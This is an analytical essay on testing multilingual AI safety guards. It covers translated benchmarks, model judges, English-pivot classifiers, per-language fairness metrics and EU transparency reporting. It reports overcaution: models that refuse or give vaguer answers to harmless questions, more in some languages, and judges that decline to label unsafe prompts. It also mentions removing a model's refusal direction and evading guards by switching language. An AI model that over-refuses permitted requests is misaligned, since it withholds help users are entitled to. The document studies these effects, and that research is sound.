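Translation or weak language skills can also distort tests of answering models at a second point, when each reply is judged safe or unsafe. To check GPT-5.2's verdicts on MultiJail, two people labelled 300 replies. Native speakers evaluated the replies in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but Zhang and colleagues used Google Translate for the other languages. The people and the model agreed on whether a reply was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. In Swahili or Javanese, this high agreement partly shows that GPT-5.2 agreed with someone reading Google's English translation.

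Language models can also refuse to judge. When Azime and colleagues compared three possible judges, many of the judgements on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked:

| Judge | Unsafe prompts in English | Unsafe prompts in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With Gemini as the judge, leaving out the failed cases would mean comparing nearly all of the unsafe English prompts with fewer than two-thirds of the African-language ones. If the judge blocks the most alarming cases, the African-language results would be based on milder prompts. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for this reason.

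Reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, with the lowest agreement in Yoruba. But they were checking labels the judge had already assigned, and people are more likely to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

### Can reviewers repair a translated test?

AfriGuard is probably the most careful attempt so far for African languages. Grok 3 first wrote scenarios set in particular countries, such as a fraudster posing as an aid agency for refugees in Goma, and then two harmless and two harmful English prompts for each scenario. Google's translation service translated the prompts into the ten languages. Native speakers checked each translation for accuracy, naturalness and changes in intent, and corrected those that needed it.

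Azime and colleagues don't report how many translations needed correcting, though their reviewers marked every translation as good or bad. The share of bad translations in each language would have directly measured how far other machine-translated tests can be trusted.

Correction removes errors, but the prompts are still translations of ideas that a language model expressed in English. A reviewer who finds a translation acceptable has no reason to replace it with what a teenager in Dakar would type. The scenarios were also less convincing for Wolof, where native speakers rated about 85% of them plausible, compared with about 99% or more for the other languages.

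The labels were also based on the English prompts, which three native speakers per language marked as safe or unsafe. In four of the ten languages, all three agreed on every prompt. The organisers had asked teams with lower agreement to review their labels, which would raise these figures. Another likely reason for the high agreement is that Grok was instructed to make the harmful prompts "highly dangerous or illegal", so the test contains few borderline cases.

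AfriGuard also compares models' results on the African-language prompts with their results on what it calls English translations. Most models did better in English, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones was about 15 points higher. But the English versions are the originals from which Google made the African-language ones, so the comparison doesn't test machine translation into English. The gap shows what a model might gain from a perfect translator, which is the most a pivot could achieve.

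People can also check a translated test by labelling it again without relying on the English labels. In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues did this for a Japanese version of an English safety test. Seven raters labelled 200 samples, and their labels matched the English ones for 79.5% of prompts and 87.5% of replies. If the raters were right, a guard that made no mistakes in Japanese would score only 79.5% on these prompts against the English labels.

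Translation probably isn't the main cause of that mismatch. People agreed about as little on the original English test, with a kappa of 0.50 for prompts compared with 0.60 in Japanese, so many items seem to be ambiguous in any language. A useful next test would repeat the comparison in a language that machines translate much less well than Japanese.

Kavumba and colleagues also translated English training data with the same method and used it to train two Japanese guards. These did about as well on the prompts as the best existing guard, with F1 scores of 88.2 and 88.5, which the researchers take as evidence that the translations are good. This evidence is weak because a mistake the method makes consistently would appear in both the training data and the test, so it would not lower the new guards' scores.

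### Better machine translation

A cheaper remedy is to improve the translation itself. *Recovered in Translation* describes a method in which a language model produces several translations of each item and ranks them over several rounds. Each candidate appears once in every position, because models tend to favour the one they read first. The method was designed for ordinary benchmarks in eight languages, including Ukrainian and Estonian. Yukhymenko and colleagues justify it by noting that people had corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global-MMLU, a widely used knowledge test in 42 languages.

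*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) focuses on safety tests, where a translator may soften the text or refuse to translate it. A reasoning model wrote three sets of instructions, which the team tried with five translators on 70 items in Thai. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed keeping the meaning and intent, mainly because it was reliable and cheap. They then used it to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages.

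In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the automatic checks at first. In the Thai trial, some failures were refusals, and others had missing messages or a broken format. The team translated the failed items again from the English, and only four were still missing at the end. Dropping all the failed items might have removed many of the most harmful requests and made the test easier.

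The 99.94% success rate is weak evidence that the translations kept their meaning, since a fluent translation with the harm removed would pass the same checks. A further screening found that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English. These items favor an English pivot, because the guard receives the original text. A model from another company judged that 99.6% of the assessed translations kept their meaning, but Al Sahili and colleagues caution that this isn't equivalent to verification by bilingual people. None of the 11 languages is as short of data as Twi or Wolof.

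Back-translation looks like an obvious way to catch lost harm, but it is a bad way to select items for testing a pivot. NVIDIA's CultureGuard team used it for training data, keeping an example only if an English guard gave the same label before and after the round trip. Suppose a developer did the same with 1,000 harmful test prompts. The guard flags 950 of them in English, and 700 of those again after the round trip. It misses the other 50 both times. The filter removes the 250 prompts whose label changed and keeps 750, so the guard's recall rises from 70% to

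700 / 750 ≈ 93%

The safeguard is no better than before. The developer has just removed the prompts that it couldn't handle.

### Tests that begin in the language

Only text originally written in the language avoids this problem completely. Bell and colleagues used toxicity datasets of this kind, and ArabicDialectSafety includes Arabic prompts that dialect speakers wrote. Neither study tested an English pivot on chatbot requests in a low-resource language, where evidence is most needed.

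LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, includes translated prompts, "transcreated" prompts, which writers adapt to the local culture, and natively written prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that only a fraction of the prompts are native and that these have no matching versions in the other languages. If a model fails on more of the native prompts in one language than in another, the prompts in that language may have been harder. They conclude that no existing safety benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous items.

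Developers of safeguards don't need all three. Someone deciding whether to use a pivot in Hausa has to compare two systems on the same Hausa messages, and it doesn't matter whether the messages have counterparts in Thai. A test for that purpose could work like this:

1. Hausa speakers write the messages from a short description of a situation, not from an English sentence. They use whatever spelling, slang and mixture of languages they would use on a phone, and write harmless messages on the same subjects as the harmful ones.
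2. Other Hausa speakers label the messages without seeing any English or any model's verdict. The developer reports how often they disagree.
3. After the labelling, bilingual people translate the messages into English.
4. The developer runs the English guard on the human translations and on the pivot's machine translations, and runs a guard that reads Hausa on the originals.

If the developer adds items originally written in English, she should translate them with a system unrelated to the one under test. Two translators are related if one was trained on the other's output, as X-Guard's was trained on Google's.

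The human translations make it possible to separate the translator's mistakes from the guard's. Suppose the guard catches 90% of the harmful messages in human translation and 66% in machine translation, and flags 6% of the harmless ones. Rearranging the recall formula gives an estimate of how often the machine keeps the harm:

q = (0.66 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) ≈ 0.71

A better translator could then raise recall by up to 24 points, and the remaining 10 would have to come from a better guard. The estimate of q is slightly too high if messages whose harmful meaning was lost in translation still sound more alarming than ordinary ones.

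Such a test can be small. With 400 harmful messages and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a good safeguard from a poor one. AfriGuard has about 2,000 prompts per language, with three annotators and a coordinator for each language.

The harder problem is that this work can distress the people who do it. Azime and colleagues had a model generate their prompts partly to reduce participants' direct and repeated exposure to disturbing material, and still provided safety training, optional breaks and access to support. Writing threats and pleas for help from scratch would be more distressing than checking them, which is a good reason to keep the harmful part of the test small and reuse it for every safeguard in that language.

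## Who bears the cost of protection that depends on translation?

The harm falls mostly on speakers of poorly translated languages, because their messages are most likely to be misclassified. They are often a small share of a service's users, so an average error rate over all users can hide the problem.

### Four costs

An English-pivot safeguard can fail these speakers in four ways:

1. Missed harm. The guard lets a harmful message through. On a social network, the people who read a threat in Amharic are mostly other Amharic speakers. A chatbot's harmful answer can hurt anyone, whatever language the request was in.
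2. Blocked speech. The guard stops a harmless message, and the sender may get an explanation in a language she can't read.
3. Slower or poorer service. The system distrusts the translation and makes the user wait, rephrase or accept a more cautious answer.
4. No service. The developer doesn't offer the product in the language, or withdraws it.

Missed harm and wrongly blocked speech often increase together. Suppose two groups of users each send 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The guard has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 for the group whose language is translated well, compared with 0.60 and 0.14 for the group whose language is translated poorly.

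| | Well-translated language | Poorly translated language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 495 of 9,900 | 1,386 of 9,900 |
| Harmless messages blocked for each harmful one caught | 5 | 23 |

Speakers of the poorly translated language get less protection and pay more than four times as much for each harmful message caught.

A developer can also reduce missed harm by lowering the guard's threshold, but the guard then blocks more harmless messages. In the extreme case, refusing every message in a language gives a recall of 1.0, but nobody can use the service in that language. A developer who publishes only recall could therefore report a perfect score without revealing that the service is unusable.

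### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of users speak a language in which the guard's recall is 0.95, and 10% speak one in which it is 0.60. The average over users is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

That looks like a small loss from 0.95, but the guard misses 40% of the harmful messages in the smaller language.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, provide a formula that shows how much the choice of average matters. They define a technology's utility in a language, u, as its performance divided by the best possible performance. The best possible recall is 1, so here u is simply the recall. Each language l also gets a weight, d, which depends on its number of speakers, n:

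d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

M_τ = sum of d_l × u_l over all languages

Languages count in proportion to their speakers when τ = 1 and equally when τ = 0, and values in between are a compromise. M is an average for any τ, so judging a safeguard by its worst-served group means using the lowest u instead. The results for the two languages in the example are as follows.

| Way of judging | Weight of the larger / smaller language | Score |
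|---|---|---|
| By users (τ = 1) | 90% / 10% | 0.915 |
| Compromise (τ = 0.5) | 75% / 25% | 0.863 |
| By language (τ = 0) | 50% / 50% | 0.775 |
| By the worst-served group | 0% / 100% | 0.600 |

The choice affects what a developer improves next. For example, she might be able to raise recall from 0.95 to 0.97 in the larger language or from 0.60 to 0.75 in the smaller one, but not both. If harmful messages are equally common in both groups, the first option catches 180 more of every 10,000 harmful messages and the second catches 150 more. Weighting by users therefore favours improving the larger language, while weighting languages equally or judging by the worst-served group favours improving the smaller one.

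Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked which languages' technology would add most to global utility if improved. Weighting languages by number of speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. An intermediate weighting favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and weighting all languages equally shifted priority towards very small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

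None of these rules is right for every purpose. Weighting by users lets a developer neglect small languages indefinitely. Weighting by language gives a language with 500 speakers as much influence as Hindi. Judging by the worst-served group could direct the whole budget to a language in which translation barely improves at any level of spending. For a safety guarantee, though, the worst case is the most informative figure, because each user wants to know whether the guard works for her. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), which applies the formula to Indian languages, weights by speakers because it aims to measure the benefit to all speakers. Weighting by speakers suits an overview of a field better than a guarantee to individual users.

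Figures for whole languages can also hide differences within them. In data that Blasi and colleagues analysed, question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. A "worst-served language" may therefore include a dialect that is served even worse.

Dropping a language can look like progress if the evaluation leaves out languages that aren't served. If the developer in the example drops the smaller language and counts only the users she still serves, her average rises from 0.915 to 0.95 and her worst case rises from 0.60 to 0.95. If she includes the dropped users with a utility of zero, her average falls to 0.855.

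### Does safety training make some users' answers worse?

Even without a fallback, the answering model's own safety training can worsen service by making its answers to harmless questions vague or overcautious, and this may affect some languages more than others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Who Pays More for Safety?* by comparing each model with a copy from which the refusal direction had been removed. They gave both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

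Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two replies was more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language L is the probability that it preferred the copy without refusals:

Cost_L = P(copy without refusals beats safety-trained model | L)

A tie counts as half a win for each version. If the two versions are equally helpful, the cost is therefore 50%. The marginal Safety Cost is the difference from English:

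MSC_L = Cost_L − Cost_English

The main experiment used 300 English questions from three benchmarks and GPT-4o's translations of them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table gives the average Safety Cost for each of the four models. One difference is off by 0.1 from the value calculated from the other columns because of rounding.

| Model | English | Average of the other five languages | Difference (points) |
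|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B (without reasoning) | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher cost, but the results clearly support this for only two of the four models. For Llama there is almost no difference on average, and for Qwen3 English users bear the higher cost.

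They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that is less active outside English, but their own figures offer little support for this. On the harmful prompts in MultiJail, safety training reduced Qwen3's unsafe replies by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other five languages. Only Korean was more than three points behind English.

They also describe a "double penalty", in which speakers of some languages get both weaker protection and less helpful answers. Gemma has the largest gap in helpfulness, but its unsafe replies fell by 78 points in English and by 76 to 79 points in the other languages. The difference in helpfulness is therefore much better established than the difference in protection.

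Even the word "cost" needs some care, because the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma in every language, as the averages below 50% show. That version's advantage was smaller outside English. Damage from removing the refusals probably doesn't explain this gap, because the altered Gemma lost more ability on ordinary tests in the other languages than in English, which would have made the gap look smaller.

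Part of the gap has other causes, however. When Yoon and colleagues compared only replies of similar length, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous, Gemma still had a gap of 6.2 points, while Qwen2.5 had none. So perhaps a third of Gemma's gap is unrelated to questions near the boundary of what is safe.

Outright refusals accounted for much of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest benchmark but little of it on the other two. On those two, both versions usually answered, but the preferred reply tended to give more practical steps or cover more of the question. A developer who counts only refusals would miss this loss, and users might miss it too because they never see the fuller answer.

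### Could bad translation explain the difference?

Yoon and colleagues think bad translation did not cause the gaps with English, for three reasons. First, the translated questions had similar scores on COMETKiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality, ranging from 0.77 to 0.83 across the five languages. Chinese had the lowest score but the smallest gap with English in both Gemma and Qwen2.5, while Korean had the highest score and one of the larger gaps. If bad translation were the cause, languages with lower scores should generally have larger gaps.

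Second, native speakers rated 50 Korean and 50 Chinese translations, which averaged almost 4.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning in each language. Third, the researchers machine-translated replies in three of the languages into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again. The average result hardly changed, so the model's original judgments of replies in those languages don't seem to have been biased.

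Both versions of a model also read the same translated question, so a bad translation would raise the Safety Cost only if it harmed the safety-trained version more than the other. That could happen if a clumsy translation made a harmless question sound more dangerous, but the ratings suggest that this was rare in Korean and Chinese. Nobody checked the Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese questions in the same way, and COMETKiwi scores aren't strictly comparable between languages.

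The argument applies only to test questions translated out of English in advance, not to a safeguard that translates live messages into English. The five languages also have far more data than Twi or Bashkir.

The effect of adding an English pivot would depend on the model. If the pivot were used for answering, Gemma would work in English, where its Safety Cost was lowest, but its users would also face errors from two translations. Qwen3 would also work in English, where its Safety Cost was highest. If the pivot were used for checking, the model would still answer in the user's language, and users would face the guard's false alarms in addition to the model's existing caution in that language.

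### Is a partial safeguard better than none?

The argument for using translation now is that some protection is better than none. An existing English classifier can be used in a new language as soon as a translation system is available, while waiting for labelled data in every language would leave many people unprotected for years. Bell and colleagues recommend translate-classify as a strong first choice when a developer can't train a classifier on suitable data, particularly where translation is good.

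The objection is that a partial safeguard can be worse than none if people believe it is complete. For example, a clinic that buys a chatbot with a guard advertised for Hausa may stop checking the chatbot's Hausa answers. If the guard's recall in Hausa is 0.60, the clinic has replaced a check that worked with one that misses 40% of harmful messages. A claim of safety is misleading unless it includes the guard's limits in each language.

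Much of this disagreement depends on what "none" means. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful messages in a language, and a guard would catch 600. On a social network where they already post, the messages would otherwise go unchecked, so the guard reduces the number that get through from 1,000 to 400. If a chatbot is not yet available in the language, launching it with the guard increases the number from zero to 400, although the chatbot may refuse some of those requests itself. The case for adding a partial safeguard to a platform people already use is therefore much stronger than the case for launching a new service with one.

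Withholding the chatbot also does harm. A farmer who speaks English can ask about pests at midnight, while her neighbour who speaks only Gikuyu has to wait for an adviser to visit. Gikuyu already has less data, worse translation and weaker safety training than English, and refusing service for those reasons penalises the neighbour again for something she can't change.

A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by limiting what the service does. An advice line could offer planting dates and weather in Gikuyu, using answers a speaker has approved, and pass questions about pesticide doses to a person. The neighbour would get less than an English speaker does, but more than with no service, and the limits are easy to explain.

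Bell and colleagues warn that translation may also widen the gap between languages, because it helped most in languages that already had plenty of data. Suppose a multilingual guard catches 55% of harmful messages in a language with plenty of data and 50% in one with little, and a pivot would raise these figures to 95% and 60%. The gap would grow from 5 points to 35, but speakers of both languages would be better protected.

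Someone who cared only about equality would reject the pivot. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark of language technology across the world's languages, measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when performance is the same in every language. For the two languages here, the pivot would raise the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.11. The developer could bring it to 0 by weakening the guard in the large language until it caught only 60% there too. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means removing an inequality by making some people worse off without helping anyone.

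The gap matters even if everyone gains. People planning abuse can switch to a less protected language, and once the pivot works for 90% of users, the developer has less commercial reason to spend money on the rest. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. If companies behave similarly, the temporary solution is likely to last longest for languages with many poor speakers. A developer can reasonably accept a wider gap for now, but should say when she will review it and what would count as closing it.

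### What EU law requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some reporting by language, though only from very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, Article 42 requires these platforms to publish:

- the number of people who moderate content, for each official language of the member states
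- the moderators' qualifications and language skills
- indicators of how accurate automated moderation is, for each official language.

The version awaiting signature, published by the Council of the European Union, limited the accuracy figures to languages "for which automated means were used". The wording that Hannes Snellman gives doesn't include this limit, so a platform can't leave out Maltese just because it has no Maltese classifier.

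Platforms must report twice a year, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules* set a deadline of the end of February 2026 for the first reports in a common format. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the format allows researchers, journalists and citizens to compare platforms.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first of these reports from eight social networks, covering July to December 2025. The instructions asked for accuracy, precision and recall in all 24 official EU languages, but few of the platforms provided them.

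| Platform | Accuracy figures by language | Overall recall, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 0.52 |
| Instagram | All 24 languages | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.87 |
| X | 7 languages | 0.99 |
| Snapchat | By country instead | 0.95 |
| TikTok | By country instead | 0.94 |
| YouTube (user content) | By country instead | 0.002 |
| Pinterest | None | 0.93 |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere describe its figures as broken down by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content and used country instead. Country is a poor substitute here, because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Germany includes whatever its Arabic and Kurdish speakers write.

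The platforms calculated these figures themselves, and YouTube's recall of 0.002 suggests that the platforms don't all measure the same thing. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, which is possible because harmful posts are rare. If 100 of a million posts are harmful, a classifier that finds 52 of them and wrongly flags two others classifies 99.995% of the posts correctly.

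The moderator figures have gaps too. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining the term. They might review pictures or read translations, and the difference matters to someone whose post they remove.

Even full compliance would leave out most of the people affected by poor translation. The 24 languages don't include Arabic, Kurdish or Ukrainian, which many people in the EU speak, and platforms have no explicit duty to report on dialects. Article 42 doesn't require platforms to disclose whether they translated posts before classifying them. Since the law requires the report in just one official language, a platform could publish it only in English, and a Maltese speaker might not be able to read the figures for Maltese.

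Official status may still help a language, as it seems to have helped machine translation of Maltese. A duty to report on a language could also give companies a reason to collect data in it. Article 42 imposes no such duty for Hausa or Quechua.

### What would make the guarantee honest?

An honest guarantee would state how well the safeguard works in each user's own language and dialect. For each one, the developer would publish the guard's recall, its false-alarm rate, the share of messages sent to a fallback, and the share refused. These figures cover the ways the safeguard can fail people, so the developer couldn't hide one kind of failure by replacing it with another. The developer would also list untested languages instead of including them in a total.

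Some AI developers already publish part of this. HaloGuard's developers broke down its errors by language group, which revealed many false alarms in Hindi that were not apparent from its overall score. Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers also report Safety Cost by default, since two models with the same refusal rate can differ in how much help they withhold.

Publishing weak results could help people get harmful messages past a guard. To address a similar problem, EU law lets platforms remove details from their published risk assessments and audits if publishing them would create serious security weaknesses. Platforms must still give regulators the full version, and the exception doesn't cover the accuracy figures by language. This division seems sensible, because an attacker would learn little more from a recall of 0.60 in Hausa than from a few attempts, but a list of the words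 the translator gets wrong would be much more useful to them.

Under a minimum standard, developers would have to meet a threshold for the worst-served group before launch, not just report its results. For example, a developer might promise not to advertise a safeguard in a language unless its recall is at least 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is at most 0.10. In a test of 400 harmful messages, the developer would need to measure a recall of about 0.84 to be reasonably sure that the true recall is at least 0.80.

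The cheapest way for a developer to meet such a standard is to stop offering the service in languages that fail it. The standard would therefore work better if it applied only to safety claims and high-risk uses. A chatbot that falls short in Gikuyu could still answer questions about planting, with a notice in Gikuyu that its safety filter is unreliable. Setting a date for the next test would make it harder for the developer to leave the notice up for years.

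Native reviewers read the original message, so they can correct errors that the figures only measure. People whose messages the system blocks should be able to appeal in their own language to someone who reads it. In a small community, the reviewer may know the sender, so the developer would have to hide names or use speakers who live elsewhere.

All of this depends on speakers' work, and it matters who pays for it. The three native speakers who checked the judge's verdicts for *Who Pays More for Safety?* were unpaid volunteers. Unpaid work is common in small academic studies, and each speaker rated only about 100 pairs of replies. But a company that asks Hausa speakers to write and label threats for free would add to the burden its safeguard already places on them.

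Paying them is affordable, at least for testing. Suppose a test has 400 harmful and 400 harmless messages, and that each takes three minutes to write, half a minute for each of three people to label, and two minutes to translate:

800 × (3 + 1.5 + 2) = 5,200 minutes, or about 87 hours

Testing in fifty languages would take about 4,300 hours, which is less than two and a half years of work for one person. Training, breaks, psychological support and separate tests for dialects would add to this. Building training data for a guard that works directly in each language would cost far more, but a company with the money to launch in fifty languages can afford to test its safeguard in them.
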